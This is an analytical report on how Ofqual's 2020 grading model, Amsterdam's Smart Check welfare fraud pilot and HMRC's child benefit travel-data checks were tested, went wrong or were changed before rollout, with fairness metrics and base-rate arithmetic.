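| GCSE English language | 706,620 | 74.5% | 99.3% |
| GCSE history | 260,468 | 55.2% | 96.1% |
| GCSE music | 34,049 | 39.3% | 82.5% |

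Across all 55 A levels, weighted by number of students, 61% of the grades in the test matched the real ones. About 287,000 of the 733,000 grades differed. Coles had wanted people to see this number while they could still object.

In its summary, Ofqual instead emphasised that in 51 of the 55 A levels, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade. That count excludes schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. Including them lowers it to 41. Ofqual had some reason to exclude them, because teachers' grades would count to some degree in most of those classes, but in a class of eight the model still had 70% of the weight.

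"Within one grade" is also an easy standard to meet. If Ofqual had given every A level student in England a B in 2019, it would have been within one grade for 68% of them. A student can lose a university place because of a single grade.

The model was less accurate for smaller classes. Ofqual showed this only in charts, but Huy Duong, a parent who had warned about the model, gave figures for A level biology in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*. He estimated that almost 35% of grades were wrong for a group of 49 students and 45% for a group of 24.

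Ofqual argued in its defence that ordinary exams are unreliable too. Two examiners can give the same script different marks, and Ofqual had published estimates of how often a student's grade matches the one a senior examiner would have given. Those estimates covered a similar range across subjects to the model's accuracy. In the transcript of Ofqual's evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), research director Michelle Meadows said that Ofqual "took some comfort" from this.

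The comparison is weaker for individual subjects. Duong cites a 96% chance that a 2018 maths grade was correct, and a 61% chance for English language. The model matched only 61% of A level maths grades and 74% of GCSE maths grades, so maths students would have been much worse off than in a normal year. English language students might not have been much worse off if their teachers had ranked them perfectly.

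### Group averages that looked reassuring

Ofqual also tested whether the model would treat some groups unfairly. It found only very weak links between the model's errors at each school and the school's proportions of girls, ethnic minorities, pupils with special educational needs and pupils from poor families. The strongest link was in GCSE history, where a school with 10 percentage points more white pupils on free school meals could expect the model to overestimate its share of grade 4s and above by 1.6 points.

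In the same analysis, schools' results in GCSE English language changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model predicted. This means that the model was holding schools too close to their past results, as Coles had said it would. Ofqual took the difference as a good sign, because a model that produces smaller changes in schools' results than a normal year is unlikely to widen the gaps between groups.

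After results day, critics argued that the model had hurt poorer students. Ofqual responded with figures in *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020). CAGs, or centre assessment grades, are the grades that schools submitted. Ofqual divided students into three groups by the deprivation of their area. The table shows the most and least deprived groups.

| A level grades | A or above: most deprived | A or above: least deprived | Gap | C or above: most deprived | C or above: least deprived | Gap |
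|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 20.0% | 27.6% | 7.6 | 72.6% | 80.3% | 7.7 |
| 2020, teachers' grades | 31.4% | 39.7% | 8.4 | 85.0% | 89.3% | 4.3 |
| 2020, after the model | 21.0% | 28.3% | 7.3 | 74.6% | 81.0% | 6.4 |

The gap was slightly narrower than in 2019 at both grade A and grade C, so Ofqual could truthfully say that its process had not widened it. The model narrowed the gap at grade A compared with the grades teachers had submitted, but widened it at grade C. Robert Halfon, who chaired the House of Commons Education Committee, quoted the grade C figures to Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor. Taylor answered that the process had given strong candidates from disadvantaged communities a better relative outcome. His answer was also consistent with the figures, because he was talking about students with high grades.

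The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Much of the difference probably came from the rule for small classes, which let teachers' grades stand and so helped schools that teach in small groups. The rule also helped some subjects far more than others, since 69% of schools and colleges had groups that small in music, compared with 9% in maths. Taylor acknowledged that the rule gave private schools an advantage, but he said that using teachers' grades alone would have given them a bigger one.

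These averages could not show whether a particular student's grade was wrong. The Office for Statistics Regulation found good checks on the data going into the UK's grading models and on the overall pattern of results, but few on individual results. After results day, the media focused on students whose grades were far from their teachers' predictions. The Office thought these cases were predictable and that the regulators should have explored them in their quality checks.

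Schools submitted their grades by 12 June, so Ofqual had two months in which it could have done a mock run. Halfon asked why it hadn't. Taylor told the committee that Ofqual had been looking at anomalies throughout June and had a way to spot likely ones. If a school's grades were not inflated overall but one student stood far above the rest, the model had probably treated that student unfairly. However, lawyers had advised that changing such grades by an extra rule would be arbitrary. Ofqual chose to leave any correction to appeals, after students had received their grades, and was working on a plan for exam boards to tell these students on results day that they had a good case.

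### Results day and the withdrawal

On 13 August the model's grades replaced the teachers' grades for 718,276 A level entries in England. The model left 58.7% of the teachers' grades unchanged and raised 2.2%. It lowered 39.1%, or about 281,000 grades, some 25,000 of them by two grades or more. Ofqual combined these figures into one in its summary, reporting that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it.

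National results were still the most generous in years. The share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019, compared with a more usual change of about one point. But students compared their grades with what their teachers had expected, and many had just lost a university place. Students protested in London, and the government, which had defended the grades for several days, reversed its position on 17 August.

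Taylor described those days to the committee. After Scotland withdrew its calculated grades, Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, responded by promising that students in England could appeal on the basis of their mock exams. Ofqual had advised that this was risky, since few students had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions. It still agreed rules for these appeals with Williamson's office and published them at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. That evening Williamson telephoned to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock and took them down.

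By then, Ofqual expected that 85% to 90% of students would get their teachers' grades through appeals, and that a small number would not get them only because they had no suitable mock result. On the Sunday, it decided that giving everyone their teachers' grades was the only orderly solution.

Ministers may not have understood how inaccurate the model was. Duong writes that Williamson pleaded ignorance, but when Halfon asked whether Ofqual had raised the model's predictive accuracy with ministers, Taylor said it had done so throughout the process. Either way, the inaccuracy had appeared before launch in the backtest, which showed that around four in ten A level grades would differ from exam grades.

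### Could any model have succeeded?

Taylor told the committee that the basic error was to think people would ever accept calculated grades. He pointed out that all four UK nations had tried them and none had won public confidence. Ofqual had also advised against them at the start. It preferred to hold exams with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them, and had considered calculated grades only if neither was possible.

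In his example, 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day and get a B, and they can see that their own exam went wrong. A model that keeps national results steady has to pick 200 students to get a B in advance, and each of them can reasonably say that an A was the most likely result. Better statistics would not have solved this, because nobody can know in March who will have a bad day in June.

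This is a strong argument against models that give every student a single grade while keeping national results close to those of earlier years. The failures in the other three nations in the same month add less to it than they seem to, because the four failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that all four models used similar ingredients: teachers' grades, rankings and past attainment. The nations also released their results within weeks of each other, and once Scotland had backed down it was harder for the others to refuse to do the same.

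The Office for Statistics Regulation called public confidence "extremely difficult" to achieve but did not call it impossible. It thought the regulators had placed a lot of confidence in their models' ability to predict individual grades and had not fully explained the uncertainty. Duong thought there should have been a compromise between holding grades down and accepting whatever teachers submitted, with a safety net for students the compromise failed.

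Greater accuracy alone probably wouldn't have saved the model. The public accepted teachers' grades that would have nearly doubled the share of A*s, from 7.7% to 13.9%, though nobody had shown that they were more accurate. Their advantage was that most of their errors favoured students. Even so, David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said he was getting more complaints about the reversal than about the original A level results. Some came from students who thought their school had graded them too low and couldn't challenge it.

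Taylor's account suggests that a remedy for students unhappy with their grades might have mattered more than a better prediction. He said that when the government chose calculated grades, it expected these students to be able to sit the autumn exams and take up a university place in January. But schools stayed closed and universities made no arrangements for late entry. By July it was clear that the autumn exams were no longer a reasonable alternative, but Ofqual still released the grades a month later.

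## A welfare fraud pilot in which the direction of bias reversed

Unlike Ofqual, which went straight from a test on old exams to grading a whole year group, Amsterdam's welfare department ran a pilot after its initial tests. It had built a model to pick out welfare applications worth investigating, found that the model was biased against migrants and men, and corrected the bias against migrants. When it then tried the model on about 1,600 live applications, the model was biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women.

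When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

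Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model combined the information into a score and flagged every application above 0.56. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings staff can inspect fairly easily.

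The developers trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' mistakes along with their knowledge. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled migrants' applications "worth investigating" more often than other people's, the model would treat whatever migrants had in common as a sign of risk. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's cooperation, reports in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the city admitted the label was open to subjective interpretation.

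### The council that advised the city to stop

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to abandon the project. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's reasons. The council thought that treating year of birth and other variables as signs of fraud was discriminatory. It objected to the city using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when, by its estimate, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

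The developers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and continued the pilot. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the full council would probably never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group".

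But the argument about the 3% was not especially emotional, and the city could not answer it by changing the variables. Even a model that never made a mistake would have had to score the 97% of applicants who had committed no fraud, so the objection did not depend on test results. The city's reply was that caseworkers already read every application, so the model would change only how the city screened people. Whether that reply is good enough is a political question, yet Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

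### A trial that affected nobody

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to flag someone wrongly if they did not have Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

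The analysts also checked the caseworkers' decisions for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

All these comparisons depend on what counts as unfair. The table shows four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated for the original model. An application is "sound" here if human reviewers saw no reason to investigate it.

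| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All flags, as a share of everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of people with sound applications | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
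| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |

Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model would have flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would have flagged 346, 137 of them wrongly. The model was far more likely to flag a sound application from a non-Dutch applicant than one from a Dutch applicant, but its flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so applicants from either group could have made a valid complaint.

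The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to these methods, advises organisations to ask first what counts as a disadvantage, and the city's choice fits that advice. For a job applicant the disadvantage is not being selected, but in a fraud check it is being selected.

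A better model could have narrowed several of these gaps at once, but it could hardly have closed them all. The measures are connected by a formula:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × d/(1 − d) × s

- b is the share of the group whose applications are worth investigating.
- d is the false discovery rate.
- s is the share of the applications worth investigating that the model flags.

The figures in the table imply that about 60% of applications from non-Dutch applicants had problems, compared with 47% of those from Dutch applicants. Even if the model had found the same share of problems in both groups, and its flags had been correct equally often, its false positive rate would have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. When the share of applications with problems differs between groups, an imperfect model that finds problems equally well in both must differ in its false positive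 rate, in how often its flags are correct, or in both.

The difference in b may be partly due to bias, since it depends on what human reviewers thought was worth investigating. If they were more suspicious of migrants, some of the flags counted as correct in the table were mistakes, and none of the four measures would reveal this.

### Changing the weight of past cases

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities and 100 with non-Western ones, and investigators labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second worth investigating. A model trained on these data can learn to associate features common among non-Western applicants with risk. The developers can weaken the association by counting each of the 40 Western cases as 1.25 cases and each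 of the 60 non-Western cases as 0.83. They do the reverse for sound applications, counting each of the 60 Western ones as 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25. Each group then has the equivalent of 50 cases worth investigating and 50 sound ones.

Amsterdam's developers applied weights of this kind to Western and non-Western nationalities, which made the two groups' false positive shares almost equal on the test data. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. Parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city did not notice this because, as a spokesperson later confirmed, its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The developers also did not try to correct the gap between men and women, and it remained.

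Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned it about this kind of problem. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

The city said in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, and that fewer people would therefore face needless checks.

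### The live pilot

Sources differ on when the pilot started. The Pulitzer Center gives March 2023 as the date officials set, openresearch.amsterdam gives April, and Lighthouse Reports gives June. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) also gives April. It cites the city's evaluation, in which Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Applicants could refuse to have the model process their data, but nobody did.

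Before a flagged application could be investigated, staff went through a checklist of six questions and decided whether to pass it on to an enforcement specialist. They were supposed to judge the case for themselves and had help interpreting the model's output.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also led to more investigations than before, and its flags were about as likely to be right as caseworkers' flags had been.

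The city's own account is more favourable. The final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that approved the project, also reports that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Part of the disagreement could come from different definitions of success, since a model that flags more people will usually find more problems in total even if its flags are no more accurate. However, that wouldn't explain a fall in false positives.

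The pilot's design made this hard to settle. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time. Çapkurt's description, in which staff used the checklist on applications the model had flagged, is closer to the first account. If that is right, the city had to compare the model's results in 2023 with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

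Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. De Zwart had recommended stopping it earlier that month. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but De Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In April 2024, the city council agreed to end the project.

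### Why the model flagged too many people

This part of the failure arose because the developers had trained the model on people who were already under suspicion, then used it to screen everyone who applied. Investigators had labelled more than 50% of the training cases as worth investigating, but in ordinary practice caseworkers flagged only around 7%.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 claims, catching 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 30% of the good ones.

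| | Half the claims are bad | 7% of the claims are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims | 500 | 70 |
| Bad claims it flags | 400 | 56 |
| Good claims it flags | 150 | 279 |
| All flags | 550 | 335 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 17% |

The two columns differ only in the base rate, which is the share of claims that are bad. When that share is 7%, the model still flags about a third of all applicants. If it were 3%, the council's figure for fraud, only 8% of the model's flags would be right.

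Smart Check flagged 26% of the applications in the pilot. If it had flagged 7%, that would have been about 110 people instead of 408. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have meant fewer needless checks but more missed problems. In the illustration, a stricter model that caught half of the bad claims and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones would flag 82 of 1,000 people at the 7% base rate, and 43% of those flags would be correct.

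The city probably didn't need a live pilot to discover this. Its own files contained the composition of the training data and the rate at which caseworkers flagged people. Anyone who compared the two could have predicted that a threshold suited to the training data would flag too many ordinary applicants.

### Why the reversal is harder to explain

The fall in the base rate does not explain why the pilot was biased against Dutch applicants, because on its own it would have made the model biased against non-Dutch applicants again. In the data behind the fairness table, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants had sound applications. Suppose that reweighting had given both groups a false positive share of 15%. The model would then have wrongly flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants with sound applications (15 out of 40) and 28% of the Dutch ones (15 out of 53). If 93%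 of both groups had sound applications, as in ordinary practice, and the model kept making mistakes at those rates, the false positive shares would have been about 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

Perhaps the developers overcorrected, and the weights that balanced the groups in old data were too strong for the applicants of 2023. This could explain the result for nationality, but it is a poor explanation for the result for women, because reweighting had left the gap between men and women roughly unchanged. Something else about the pilot must have differed from the test.

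One difference was how people judged whether a flag was right. In the earlier trial, investigators re-examined old applications, while staff in the pilot worked through a checklist on live ones. If the pilot staff applied a different standard, the measured bias could have changed without any change in the model's behaviour. The pilot's pattern also resembled the bias the city had found in its caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. That may be a coincidence, and nobody has shown that the staff's judgements caused the reversal.

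The difference between women and men could also have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,582 applicants were women and that 300 of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean that about 165 women and 135 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model had no underlying bias between men and women, a gap at least this large would appear about 5% of the time. With 200 wrong flags it would appear about 13% of the time, and with 408, about 2%. Lighthouse Reports also compared applicants in eight overlapping ways, including by three age limits and two kinds of parenthood, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will show a bias by chance.

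So chance is a plausible explanation for the gap between women and men, though not an especially strong one. It is harder to judge whether chance explains the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls that gap substantial, but a smaller group of non-Dutch applicants would make the estimate less certain. The data have other weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

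Fairness test results call for caution. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) treats a measured gap as an estimate and cites work by Barrainkua and colleagues showing that sampling variation can flip a test's conclusion. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) finds that for very small groups, a gap of any size may be inconclusive evidence of bias. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the researchers built the same gap into groups of different sizes. Their method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs with a group of five people and about 95% with a group of 120.

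This makes the kind of bias de Zwart described hard to check. A pilot with 1,582 applicants might include only a few dozen migrant women from one part of the city, and the model would wrongly flag only some of them. Finding no bias in such a small group is weak evidence that none exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating these cases as unresolved and looking at other evidence, such as which features a model uses and how those features relate to group membership. Reviewers can examine that evidence before a pilot starts.

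### Rotterdam, where nobody ran the test

Amsterdam found its problems partly because it looked for them. Rotterdam used a welfare fraud model from 2018 to 2021 and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that the consulting firm Accenture built Rotterdam's model, which used 315 variables and was trained on known fraud cases. When Lighthouse Reports later tested the model, a mother from outside the Netherlands who had money problems had one of the highest-risk profiles. Her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch.

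The Dutch government had told parliament, in an answer published on Officiële bekendmakingen, that the model's inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality, and that staff screened its output to prevent unnecessary investigations. Leaving out nationality gave little protection, because the variables included neighbourhood and enrolment in a language course, both related to migration. Several others concerned motherhood and past partners. Van Schie and colleagues argue that reviewers could have identified the danger before launch by examining these categories and the history of Dutch welfare policy. They seem right about the direction of the bias, but reviewers couldn't have worked out its size from a list of variables.

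The same method would probably have been less useful in Amsterdam. Smart Check had far fewer variables, and its developers had already removed the most obviously suspect ones. A reviewer could not have predicted from variables such as assets or the number of addresses on file that a model would favour Dutch nationals in one year and other applicants in the next.

### Did the review fail?

Amsterdam consulted experts, assessed the effects on human rights, tested for bias, corrected what it found and published a description of the model. It then told the public that the model, Smart Check, was fairer and more accurate than its staff. Critics can reasonably object that the city went on to use Smart Check on people who needed money to live on, and could not show that either claim was true. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a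 member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

The pilot can also be seen as the part of the review that worked. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, had humans review flags before any investigation, measured bias as well as accuracy, and stopped within months when the results were poor. The model wrongly flagged at most 408 people, some of whom may have gone through a stressful investigation for nothing. By comparison, HMRC opened more than 23,000 child benefit enquiries before it changed course.

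The second view is stronger, mainly because the earlier checks could not have revealed a reversal that appeared only in new applications. But the city could have foreseen the excess of flags and spared many of those 408 people. It would also have learned more from the pilot if it had sent a random half of the applications through the old screening. It could then have determined whether Smart Check was more or less biased than caseworkers handling similar applicants at the same time.

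Without that comparison, Groot Wassink had to decide whether the model was free of bias, and he stopped the pilot because the city could not rule bias out with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do so, and says the important questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the undesirable kinds. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, made a similar complaint. The city returned to a manual process that it had itself found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare system.

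The Participation Council deserves some credit for warning of discrimination through variables such as year of birth, which the city removed. But it had not predicted that the model would be biased against Dutch nationals and women, and apparently neither had anyone else. The council also opposed Smart Check because it scored every applicant in order to find a few frauds, an objection that would have applied even if the model had treated every group equally. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, was not surprised by the result. When the reporters asked her about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always maintained that it existed there too.

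## Changes made between an approved pilot and its national rollout

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because its pilot went badly. HMRC's pilot of its child benefit checks went well, at least by HMRC's own measures, but HMRC then used a different process for the national rollout.

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, and claimants must normally live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so if the family moves abroad without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC originally estimated this loss at £10 million to £30 million a year. In 2021 it began discussing a remedy with the Home Office, which receives passengers' details from airlines.

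### How the pilot worked

HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office looked for people whose flight records suggested they had been out of the country for at least 12 weeks, and found 4,262 matches. It warned HMRC not to rely on these records alone. Airlines submit them before departure, so they include people who cancelled their trips. The pilot also used no ferry or rail data, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

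HMRC's staff therefore checked the matches before they contacted anyone. They removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant's death. Experienced compliance staff then searched payroll records for signs that claimants still had a job in the UK. This took judgement, because a person on a British payroll may work abroad, and an occupational pension doesn't show where someone lives. The payroll check removed another 527 matches, but it couldn't help self-employed people, who aren't on a payroll.

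HMRC stopped the payments of the remaining 3,656 claimants immediately and wrote to them asking for proof of residence. If a claimant didn't reply, HMRC ended the claim. It found 2,245 of the 3,656 claimants (61%) ineligible and estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments. Some of the 2,245 may have been eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up. HMRC projected a return of £14 for every pound spent over five years, while the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect at least £3.

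The Digital Economy Act 2017, which allowed the two departments to share this data, requires a pilot first. The Debt and Fraud Information Sharing Review Board, a cross-government panel, recommended the pilot in November 2023. In 2025 the board reviewed the results and recommended wider use, and HMRC had final approval by July.

### Three changes that seemed minor

HMRC's operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided on two changes to the process at a workshop in May 2025 to prepare for the rollout. A third change happened without anyone deciding on it.

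The first change was to move the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and thought the check was too complicated for them to carry out at the start. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave a less specific reason in evidence published as the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). He said that staff had wanted to "streamline" the process and had wrongly judged that the move would have no material effect.

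HMRC stopped the payments when it opened an enquiry, so moving the payroll check to the end meant that a parent with a steady job in Leeds would lose the money before HMRC looked for evidence of the job. The final decisions should still have been about as accurate as before, because a caseworker would look at the payroll records before deciding whether to end a claim.

The second change was to the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there can keep their child benefit under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. HMRC added standard questions from other compliance work, but sent them to everyone who had travelled to these countries, whatever their nationality. The form went from 14 questions in the pilot to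 73. HMRC didn't test the longer form or show it to its own customer service specialists. It believes most people in the rollout received this form.

The third change was that the Home Office searched the previous five years of travel data for absences, instead of the 12 months it had used in the pilot. HMRC told the auditors that it had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The data-sharing agreement allowed the longer period, and the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC had no obvious reason to suspect a difference. But the people matched could still be very different. With five years of data, HMRC could stop payments for a child who had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

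The changes also made each other worse. Simon Pilbrow, a Tesco worker from Staines, told The Detail (*HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*) that HMRC stopped his child benefit in October 2025 because it had no record of his return from a five-day family trip to Vienna in 2023. The Home Office would not have looked at that trip if it had used only 12 months of data. Even with five years of data, an upfront payroll check would probably have found his job. Instead he received the 70-question form and a request for bank statements, a school letter and hospital records.

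HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official had been responsible for the checks as a whole and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes. HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September, then increased the number quickly. It realised around mid-October that something was wrong, but it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its highest weekly total. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

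### Families who came home through Dublin

Many people in Northern Ireland use Dublin airport. Those who flew out of Belfast and came back through Dublin crossed the land border on the way home, which left no record of their return in the data the Home Office was using, so they appeared to have left the UK for good.

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) reported that 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. Across the whole rollout, the share was about 61%.

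Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told the committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. That explanation is not very convincing. If 90% of those 140 people had been eligible, that would have been 126, compared with about 64 at the rate in the rest of the pilot. Chance could hardly produce a gap that large, and a simple count by nation would have revealed it. The problem may have been rarer in the pilot, which covered a shorter period of travel. But HMRC didn't need pilot results to discover it, since the gaps in travel data between the UK and Ireland were already documented.

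### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

HMRC's 61% figure for the pilot is a share of the enquiries it opened. In the pilot, staff used a payroll check to remove people with jobs before opening an enquiry. In the rollout they did this afterwards, so the same calculation would make the rollout look worse than it was. The National Audit Office instead compared all the matches HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed.

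| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check cannot explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures include the people the check removed. HMRC attributes the fall to a change it made in October 2025, after the complaints began, when it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agreed that this had probably made it easier to pass. HMRC also said that the payroll check it brought back that month was less strict than the original. Some people counted as eligible in the rollout might therefore have failed in the pilot. The five years of travel data may also have produced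 weaker matches. Nobody can separate these effects using the totals, which the auditors took from HMRC's unaudited records.

The rollout's early results understated the share of incorrect claims because eligible parents tended to reply quickly, while HMRC had to wait before it could close the cases of people who never answered. In Marks's monthly figures, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible in November and December 2025, but 41% were by February. By July 2026 the figure was 39%, and HMRC put the savings at about £60 million.

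The table shows how much harm the missing payroll check did. When HMRC ran the check late, it restored payments to 5,327 families, most of whom would probably never have lost them under the pilot's process. Those 5,327 were 38% of the 14,156 families whose payments HMRC stopped and who turned out to be eligible or to have a job in the UK. The other 8,829 would have lost their payments even if HMRC had kept the check where it was in the pilot.

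### Eligible families in the pilot

The pilot had the same problem on a smaller scale. HMRC stopped payments to 1,411 families who turned out to be eligible, which was 39% of everyone it suspended. HMRC did not regard this as a failure. It monitored the number of suspected frauds, the losses prevented and the share of opened cases that proved fraudulent or incorrect. Each eligible family it suspended lowered that share slightly, by the same amount whether the family went without money for a week or three months.

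By these measures the pilot did better than HMRC's other child benefit checks, in which about 50% of enquiries found fraud or error. HMRC took the pilot's higher rate as support for its policy of stopping payments first. It also had another reason for the policy, according to an internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Suspension had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility", so HMRC expected to stop eligible people's payments and saw some use in doing so.

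In its plan for the first year of the national rollout, 2025-26, HMRC expected to find 20,475 ineligible claims. If the rollout had followed the pilot exactly and the pilot's results had held, families would have had a shorter form and HMRC would have found more than twice as many incorrect claims. But HMRC would also have suspended payments to about 12,900 eligible families, not far short of the 14,156 in the rollout that caused the outcry.

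In its equality impact assessment, HMRC expected only a small burden for these people and predicted that the checks would affect less than 1% of child benefit recipients. The second prediction was correct, since the checks affected 23,794 of 6.9 million recipients, or about 0.3%. HMRC preferred the checks to asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. That comparison is reasonable if the only burden is paperwork, but a family with two children also loses nearly £45 a week at 2026-27 rates when its payments stop. HMRC told a father in Devon, who had been to Ireland for his sister's funeral, that restoring his payments could take up to ten weeks after it received his documents.

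The assessment also noted that women, ethnic minorities and people from other countries are over-represented among claimants. But the burden on them depended on the form and on how long their payments stopped.

### What the board had approved

The review board had to decide whether sharing the data was lawful, necessary and secure. HMRC was responsible for how it used the matches afterwards. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC considered the payroll check part of its internal process and therefore not covered by the board's approval.

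During the pilot, HMRC had to tell the board about variations, which could include changes that led to people receiving letters or losing payments. This duty ended just as the number of people affected was about to increase more than sixfold. The board had endorsed a procedure for requests for variations in February 2019, according to the Cabinet Office's *Collated DEA Review Board Minutes to Nov 2025* (2025). In July 2025 the board used its powers to examine a change to another pilot, in the government's One Login service, and discussed the components of the risk flags.

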